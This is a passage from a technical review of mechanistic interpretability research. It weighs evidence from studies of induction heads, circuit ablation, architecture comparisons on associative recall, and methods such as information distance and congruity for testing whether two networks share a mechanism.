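Sabry and Belz distinguish between a circuit being visible and being load-bearing: an induction head is visible if its attention follows the copying pattern, and load-bearing if removing it damages the behavior more than removing a random head does. They removed the top 2% of heads by induction score in each layer, which in models this small rounds up to one head per layer. Each cell in the table gives the change in function-probe accuracy relative to the intact model, first after removing these heads and then after removing one random head per layer.

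| Training data | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | −22.6% / +17.0% | −14.6% / −4.2% | −19.5% / −4.0% |
| Forward snippets | −4.9% / +7.3% | −10.3% / +3.8% | −14.5% / −2.6% |
| Reversed snippets | −5.3% / +5.3% | −8.3% / −1.2% | −12.9% / +0.7% |
| Mixed snippets | −19.2% / 0.0% | −12.5% / 0.0% | −8.7% / −4.0% |

Removing the induction heads reduced performance more than removing random heads in all 12 models, and the natural-text model had the largest drop at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that training on natural text makes the model depend on a few heads, while training on snippets creates redundant ones.

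The two smaller model sizes provide good evidence for their broader point that a stronger induction signature need not bring better few-shot performance. The evidence for the claim about concentration is weaker. At 1 billion parameters, 12 of the 30 heads removed from the natural-text model had a positive induction score, compared with 6 of the 30 removed from the forward-snippet model. The natural-text model could have lost more simply because the ablation removed twice as many working induction heads.

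The percentages also don't show how much accuracy remained. The natural-text model fell from 20.0% to 16.1%, still above the intact forward-snippet model's 15.2%. Removing the heads from both models reduced the natural-text model's lead from 4.8 points to 3.1, so about two-thirds of the lead did not depend on those heads.

The results at the smallest size are very noisy. Removing random heads raised the natural-text model's accuracy from 5.3% to 6.2%, a relative increase of 17%. Removing induction heads lowered it by 1.2 points, only slightly more than that chance gain of 0.9 points.

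Sabry and Belz also chose heads by induction score alone, so some of the damage from their ablations may come from losing FV heads, a confound Yin and Steinhardt raised. This confound may matter less here than in a fully trained model, because FV heads appeared in Pythia only after roughly 34 billion tokens, and the largest Bi-Induct models were trained on about 20 billion. If those models had few FV heads, the ablations reflect an early stage of training, when induction heads probably matter more.

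The snippets displaced natural text, which may also explain the weaker probe results. There was one snippet for every four natural examples on average, so snippets took up about a fifth of the training sequences if each filled its own. The snippet models had higher perplexity at every size, so they were worse at predicting text in general. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that displacement may account for part of the trade-off. Replacing the same amount of text with random tokens that never repeat would separate the effect of losing text from the effect of training on copying.

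It is also unclear how much the function probes measured learning from demonstrations. When Sabry and Belz shuffled the demonstrations' labels, the largest natural-text model scored 17.4%, compared with 20.0% on intact prompts. Most of its accuracy did not depend on correct pairs, so the induction heads may have mattered mainly for following the format or copying from the query.

### Practice at combining definitions

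*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on prompts where copying gives the wrong answer. One prompt defines endings for made-up words: "big" adds -or, "small" adds -il, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. It then gives examples of every combination except "big many", and the model has to produce the "big many" form of "wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending from the closest example, "big one zud = zud-or-um", gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 language models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not.

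Yang and colleagues then trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model that copied, on another billion tokens. They replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents that define endings and ask for combinations, using words and endings that never appear in the test. At the start, the model gave the copied answer 82% of the probability it assigned to the two candidates. After 50 million tokens, of which about 1.5 million were synthetic, that share was close to zero. By the end, when offered no choices, the model wrote the correct form in 99.4% of cases, compared with 1.3% after training on ordinary text alone. Its loss on general text hardly changed. Real passages that define a term and later use it had no such effect.

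The training also changed which part of the prompt controlled the answer. Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the answer position to either the ending in the closest demonstration or the requested word "many". Blocking the ending had the larger effect before training, while blocking the requested word had the larger effect afterward. This shows more than a change in accuracy, but it does not identify the circuit.

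Suppressing the copying route did not produce the same result. In a 360-million-parameter version of the model, a training penalty reduced ten copying heads' attention to the closest ending from about a third to under 1%. The model then gave the two candidates similar probabilities but never wrote the correct form on its own. Disrupting 16 induction heads in Pythia-2.8B lowered accuracy on combinations shown in the prompt from 81% to 56%, but raised accuracy on the missing combination only from 5% to 11%. Induction heads therefore support copying here, but disabling them does not by itself make a model combine definitions.

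The models improved only on the kind of exercise they had practiced. Yang and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of added weights, on the same documents for five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All five wrote the missing form in at least 91% of cases, but none met the criterion for improvement on other composition tasks. OLMo-2's accuracy on SCAN, which tests turning commands into sequences of actions, fell by 17 to 22 points. For a different set of exercises, a language model rewrote real documents to include definitions of labels followed by questions about them. Training on these exercises raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy by 17.6 points on a question-sorting task with made-up labels, but did not change its performance on the word-ending task.

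If one general mechanism for combining information in a prompt served all these tasks, strengthening it for word endings should have helped with the others. The larger models had room to improve on those other tasks, so the lack of transfer is evidence against a shared mechanism. The evidence is not conclusive, because the adapters may have learned a shortcut for one format and left a more general mechanism unchanged.

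Training on artificial prompts can also produce correct answers through a different process than training on ordinary text. During OLMo-2-7B's pretraining, the requested word gained control over the answer between 336 and 630 billion tokens, but accuracy did not exceed chance until about 1.5 trillion. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, both changes occurred within the first 20 steps. The closest ending also continued to influence the fine-tuned model strongly, whereas in the models that learned from ordinary pretraining its influence fell to 28–56% of its peak. The comparison involves different models, but it is a reason to be cautious about testbeds, which learn only from artificial prompts.

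### Predictions from a synthetic playground

Findings about network design are easier to carry over than data, because they don't displace any training text. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a set of these findings by training 64 language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The findings came from an earlier part of the same series, which trained networks with fewer than 100 million parameters on synthetic tasks, an approach Allen-Zhu calls a playground.

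The main finding was about Canon layers, which add to each token's activation a weighted sum of the activations of that token and the three before it. Other findings were about linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size running memory. Gated linear attention (GLA), the simplest one tested, lets old information fade and adds the new. Gated DeltaNet also corrects what it has stored, and Mamba2 uses a different update that is also more elaborate than GLA's.

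| Playground finding | 1.3B parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8B parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Held in every comparison |
| Among linear models, Canon layers help GLA most and Mamba2 least | Not visible | Held |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Differences within noise | Held on the benchmark average |
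| With Canon layers, a reduced position signal helps on texts longer than those in training | Held | Held |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving facts from the prompt | Gap present but less convincing | Held |
| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly | All models failed | Nearly all models close to guessing |

Canon layers raised the transformers' average on 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. In each setting, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them. Gated DeltaNet led GLA by up to 1.1 points without Canon layers, but the two were within 0.3 points of each other at every size when both had them. Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers still led by about one point on MMLU in the two larger sizes.

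Each prompt in the retrieval test gave five people's birth years and ended with a question about one of them. With 500 tokens of unrelated text between the birth years and the question, transformers answered at least 99.5% of the questions correctly and linear models between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model exceeded 73.3%, while the two largest transformers stayed above 97%. These prompts contain no worked examples, so they test how well a model finds information in a prompt rather than in-context learning itself.

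The prediction about multi-step retrieval remains untested at this scale. The question gave the birth years of three people, matched each of three other people to someone in the first group born in the same year, and asked when one person in the second group was born. Guessing would score 33.3%. The largest transformers reached about 50% and every other model stayed within 5 points of guessing, so their scores cannot show which design learns the skill faster.

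### What a correct prediction shows

A correct prediction is stronger evidence than a match found afterward, because the builder can't adjust the testbed to fit results that don't exist yet. Several of these predictions were also risky, because the intermediate runs had shown no clear benefit from Canon layers and improvements found at small scale often shrink at larger scale. Allen-Zhu cites a study of new training algorithms in which claimed savings of 29 to 50% fell to at most 9% against well-tuned baselines.

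There are reasons to discount the success somewhat. Allen-Zhu was testing his own playground, and because each run was expensive, he varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new random seeds. The large runs used better data and more tokens than the intermediate ones, so either could have made the differences visible. He also treats a missing difference as a sign that the experiment was too insensitive. This reading is reasonable when every model is guessing, and the later success of Canon layers supports it in one case. But if he explained every failed prediction this way, no result could show the testbed to be wrong, so each failed prediction needs a follow-up experiment in which the models can do the task.

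A correct prediction about which design scores higher doesn't establish the mechanism. In the playground, a Canon layer in the first block alone recovered only a small part of the gain in multi-step reasoning, and most of the gain came from later layers. This suggests that easier induction doesn't fully explain the improvement, although a Canon layer can carry out the first step of an induction circuit by copying information about each token to the next position. The prediction that Canon layers help would have been correct whether or not easier induction was the reason.

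Allen-Zhu suggests that GLA and Gated DeltaNet nearly tie because Gated DeltaNet's extra machinery does little more than mix neighboring tokens. The evidence consists of benchmark scores and training curves. With Canon layers, the two models' loss curves nearly coincide, even in their small rises and falls. But both models trained on the same batches of text in the same order, so a difficult batch would raise both losses at the same step, whatever each model computes internally. Removing the correction step from a trained Gated DeltaNet, with and without Canon layers, would test the explanation more directly.

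Predictions about interventions are more informative about mechanism than predictions about scores. For example, Dong and colleagues' prediction about two-way tasks restricts what a task vector can contain. Similarly, the playground result about later layers suggests that disabling Canon layers late in a large transformer should harm multi-step retrieval more than disabling the one in the first block. Other researchers could test this on the 16 transformers whose weights Allen-Zhu has released, although a model that scores about 50% where guessing gives 33% has little accuracy to lose.

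## Testing directly whether two networks compute the same way

A more direct way to compare mechanisms is to run the same intervention on two networks with similar scores and see whether they respond alike. Associative recall is a convenient task for this. The network reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", and must supply the value paired with that key, here 3.

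### Equal scores on associative recall

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small networks of seven designs on this task, with 32 pairs per sequence. They then changed the key in the relevant pair, which removed the information needed for the answer, and restored the original activation at one position between the first and second layers. If restoring the value's position repairs the answer, the first layer has already attached the key to its value, as an induction circuit would. If restoring the final position repairs it, the first layer has already retrieved the answer by itself. For the largest networks of the five more successful designs, the probability of the correct answer was:

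| Design | Normal sequence | Value's position restored | Final position restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

The Based architecture alternates linear attention with short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it, much as Canon layers do. It matches the transformer in score and in response to the intervention. Mamba scores nearly as well but responds in the opposite way, so Arora and colleagues first concluded that it retrieves the answer without induction.

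Arora and colleagues revised this conclusion after looking inside Mamba's layers, which also contain short convolutions that Mamba needed to learn the task. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that had learned it to some degree, the first layer's convolution carried information about the key to the start of the next pair, and the rest of the layer retrieved it from there. They count this as induction, because the network first associates the key with its value and then looks the pair up. On that reading, Mamba and the transformer share an algorithm but have different circuits. The first intervention did not reveal the similarity because both of Mamba's steps take place within one layer.

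Mamba's circuit also depends on the task. In a second task, an artificial grammar determined which tokens belonged together, and other tokens could separate a key from its value. Mamba learned this task even without short convolutions, giving the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based. This time, restoring the value's position repaired most of Mamba's performance, so it had learned a two-layer induction circuit like the transformer's. A network's design and score are therefore not enough to predict its circuit.

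### Equal accuracy, different circuit sizes

Even networks with the same design and perfect accuracy can differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each to report whether a sequence of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones so far. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the units that carried the answer, they had a network read two different beginnings of a sequence, copied the values of some hidden units from the second reading into the first, and let the network continue. If the copied units carried the answer, the output should follow the second beginning. The smallest set that did this more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

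They found similar differences in language models on a task called indirect-object identification. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then has John give a drink to someone, for example, the model has to supply "Mary". OpenAI's GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer. Five models with the same architecture, differing from one another only in random seed, needed two. When He and colleagues raised the required success rate from 90% to 95%, some of those five needed two heads and others needed three. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate.

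These counts do not show that the networks use different algorithms, because a difference of one head may be a small difference in degree. Suppose the best pair of heads succeeds 95.1% of the time in one model and 94.9% in another. The two models behave almost identically under the intervention, but at the 95% threshold the first has a two-head circuit and the second needs at least three heads. In one GPT-2 model, the circuit size went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

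Sampling error makes such counts even less reliable. When the best set fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, the usual method of testing every set on the same 100 prompts wrongly declared one sufficient 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the error rate was still 16%. Although a single working set shows that its size is sufficient, showing that no smaller set would work requires testing all the smaller ones. Testing all pairs of heads took roughly 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model for the larger models that He and colleagues tested.

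### Information distance

He and colleagues also worked out when an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism at all. Suppose an experimenter can choose among several measurements, such as reading the output or recording a hidden unit. The information distance is

D = max over w, min over rivals of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ Pₐ′)

where wₐ is the share of trials spent on measurement a, Pₐ gives the probabilities of its results under the actual mechanism, and Pₐ′ gives them under a rival mechanism that would make the claim false. The minimum selects the rival that is hardest to tell apart from the actual mechanism, and the maximum selects the best way to divide up the trials. The KL divergence, described earlier as a coding cost, is also the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio from one trial.

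If some rival gives the same probabilities as the actual mechanism for every available measurement, each term in the sum is zero, so D is zero and the likelihood ratio stays at 1 no matter how many trials the experimenter runs. If D is greater than zero, the experimenter needs at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average to establish the claim with an error probability of at most α.

For example, suppose that a network either has an induction head or forms a task vector, and that both would produce identical outputs. Reading the output contributes nothing to D. Now suppose that a certain hidden unit is active on 80% of trials in a network with an induction head and on 50% in one with a task vector. If the network has an induction head, recording that unit gives

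D = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

With α = 0.05, the experimenter needs at least 3.0/0.19 ≈ 16 trials on average. No number of output measurements could have replaced them.

He and colleagues built a pair of this kind. One system has four noisy units that each take input from the other three, and the other passes a signal along a chain. Two time steps after the input is set, the two systems' outputs have exactly the same probabilities, so an experimenter who sees only the input and the output at that delay cannot tell the systems apart. But integrated information, which a theory of consciousness uses to measure how far a system works as a whole, is 0.28 bits for the first system and zero for the chain. Recording a single interior unit identifies the system with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four trials.

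The information distance between the systems also depends on the experiment, because reading their outputs at another delay might distinguish them. Townsend's work on memory search used this possibility. One gradient step and linear copying are harder to tell apart, because their information distance is zero in any experiment that observes only outputs.

Recording activations doesn't guarantee an answer either. In the four-unit system, when one unit was left unrecorded, mechanisms whose integrated information differed by up to 1.13 bits could produce identical one-step data. In a five-unit system with two hidden units, longer recordings still could not distinguish some mechanisms, but setting one of the hidden units did. A comparison based on a few layers or positions of a language model could also fail to distinguish different mechanisms.

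### Several explanations of one small network

Mechanistic evidence can also be ambiguous when researchers can access every part of a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

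Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. When they interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. XOR can also be computed by several algorithms. One checks that at least one input is true and that the two are not both true, while another checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 matches in which every intervention had the predicted effect, including at least one for each candidate.

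The count of 85 exaggerates the problem, because circuits that differ by one unneeded connection are counted separately. The perfect matches for two different algorithms are more serious, because intervening on intermediate steps is the standard way to show that a network uses an algorithm. A researcher who tested only one of the two algorithms would have found perfect support for it. So a testbed and a language model may both pass such a test for the same algorithm and still compute the answer differently.

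When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A language model does many tasks with the same parts, so it may allow fewer interpretations than a network trained only on XOR, but nobody can list all of its circuits to check.

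### Different circuits in the same language model

If one network has several valid circuits, two researchers can extract different circuits from it without either being wrong. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word after a repeated series of five words, which induction heads do well. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed control condition. For each model and condition they extracted three circuits, 75 in all, by testing the connections between components one by one and removing those that barely affected the model's output.

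The low overlap between circuits from different bands, which made them look specialized, came mostly from the extraction procedure. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of all the connections that appeared in either, compared with 38% for two circuits from the same band. Connections found for only one band also improved performance on the other bands, by 81 to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, patching activations from one band into another made the output follow the patched activations at least 94% of the time, as often as patching within a band did.

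To check that these tests do not always find circuits interchangeable, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. With one cue, the network had to copy from the prompt, and with another, it had to answer from a table memorized in training. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules shared about 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a difference in mechanism, at least in a small network where the two routes are clearly separate.

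Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, changed the extraction method instead of the words and got a less reassuring result. Thousands of combinations of published settings were applied to GPT-2 small on indirect-object identification, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Pairs agreed about 60% of the time on whether an example was answered correctly, but nearly all of that agreement was expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

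Mahale presents this as a reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues, but many of the circuits were poor. A third of them had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time. They had not captured the model's behavior, so their disagreement is weak evidence about whether good circuits are interchangeable. The largest circuits were about 95% accurate and agreed on 92% of examples, but their kappa was still below 0.05, which suggests that their few errors fell on different examples. In the Pythia study, circuits from the four larger models agreed on 78 to 93% of examples, and high accuracy may explain much of that agreement too. Transferring connections and patching activations between bands gives better evidence that those circuits are interchangeable.

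The two studies are compatible. When one method extracts circuits from a model on different words, those circuits can be interchangeable, but circuits from different methods may fail on different inputs. Neither result justifies inferring different mechanisms from different connections.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, also looked for alternatives among individual neurons. The study used questions that require two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. In small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and gave them the values they had on the simpler question about the main character. This usually moved the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one, such as from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In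 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference.

Alternative neuron groups were more common when the model was less confident, appearing in 13 of 15 less confident cases and 4 of 13 more confident ones. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs to be tested on new cases. The groups had similar effects on rephrasings of the same question but much weaker effects on other questions. Two neuron groups may therefore be interchangeable on one prompt but not across a task.

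Another of Yavuz's experiments shows a limit of ablation. Setting 12 neurons in a Qwen model to zero reduced its preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons were therefore load-bearing in the same sense as the induction heads in the previous section. But replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the values barely changed between questions. The neurons therefore seemed to carry no information about the particular country. Finding load-bearing parts in both a testbed and a language model does not establish that those parts carry the same information.

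Many studies evaluate a circuit by selecting attention heads and keeping every connection leaving them, which can make two networks' circuits look more alike than they are. When Bayat Makou and colleagues applied this method to the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only those common connections. Two networks could therefore appear to share a circuit because they have similar heads, even if those heads send information to different places.

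### The congruity test

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid comparing single circuits. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if the networks that can implement one are the same as those that can implement the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so their congruity test makes a sample by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It works as follows:

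1. For each of the two models, find components whose removal or alteration leaves its behavior on the task unchanged.
2. Alter some of these components to create two variants of each model. The variants should still use the original algorithm.
3. Run all the variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
4. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly a linear formula predicts the activations of one from those of the other, in both directions.
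5. Check whether a variant of the first model is at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of the second model. Score 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, then do the same starting from the second model.
6. Repeat for n rounds and add up the scores to get s. The congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the activations don't indicate which model a variant came from, the sibling should be closer about half the time. Ten rounds give 20 comparisons, so s would be about 10 and congruity about 1. If the sibling is closer in 19 of the 20, s/n is 1.9 and congruity is 0.1. The test estimates only whether two models share an algorithm, not what that algorithm is.

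Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates, and translated each into a transformer. They generated 100 variants of each transformer with different architectures and weights, and all 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

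Sun and Toneva next applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect-object identification. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for this task, while Pythia models of different sizes share another. They made ten variants of each model by altering components outside those circuits and compared their activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the families. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. He and colleagues' head counts differed even between GPT-2 models of the same size, so congruity seems less sensitive to small differences in a circuit than head counts are.

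The result for language models calls for caution because models in the same family share training data and many design choices, which could make their activations similar even if they use different algorithms. Sun and Toneva avoided this problem in the calibration networks, where they knew each algorithm and varied the architecture. A useful control would be to compare two models from one family that solve a task in different ways. Two of the smaller Pythia models also had raised congruity with GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

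The formula can also produce a false match. Suppose the variants of one model are nearly identical, while those of the other are widely scattered around them. The first model's variants are always closest to each other and score 1 in every round, while the second model's variants are always closer to the first model's variants than to each other and score 0. Then s/n is 1 and congruity is a perfect 1, although the two sets of variants are easy to tell apart. Reporting each model's scores separately would expose this.

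### Applying congruity to a testbed and a language model

Sun and Toneva suggest that if a small model is equivalent to a large one on some task, researchers could study the small model to understand the large one. Researchers who build testbeds hope to do the same. But Sun and Toneva compare hand-built networks with each other, or language models with each other. No known study uses congruity to compare an in-context learning testbed with a language model.

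Such a study would first need a task that both networks can do on matching inputs. Most regression testbeds take lists of numbers directly, whereas a language model takes tokens. Markov chains and the copying task from the Pythia study are easier to give to both networks, because an experimenter can write each state as a letter or word. Both networks would also have to do the task about equally well. If the language model makes different predictions, the networks already compute different functions, and a low congruity score adds little information.

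The activations also have to be comparable. An activation in Gibson and colleagues' main Markov-chain network has 64 numbers, while one in LLaMA-7B has 4,096. With only 200 prompts and one activation per prompt, a linear formula with 4,096 inputs can fit almost any 64 numbers perfectly, so the experimenter would need many more prompts or a check on prompts left out of the fit. Predicting the language model's activations from the testbed's could instead give a large distance even if the networks use the same algorithm, because the language model's activations contain much that is unrelated to the task and cannot be predicted from the testbed. Patching could help isolate the part of the language model's activations that the task depends on, so that the comparison could focus on it.

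Finally, the experimenter must know which parts of each network are irrelevant to the task. This is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because the experimenter only has to find parts whose removal does no harm. But parts that are harmless to remove one at a time may compensate for each other, so each variant needs its own check. In a small testbed, such as a two-layer network with one attention head per layer, nearly every part may be necessary, which leaves little to alter. Training more copies with new random seeds is not a safe substitute, because Gibson and colleagues found that the seed alone can determine whether a network forms an induction head or a task vector.

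Those two Markov-chain circuits would be a good test of congruity before anyone uses it to compare a testbed with a language model. In a wide enough network, the experimenter can control which circuit forms by forcing the second attention layer to attend evenly. Congruity should be high between networks with the same circuit and low between networks with different ones. If it failed to distinguish the circuits, a high score between a testbed and a language model would be weak evidence that they share a mechanism.
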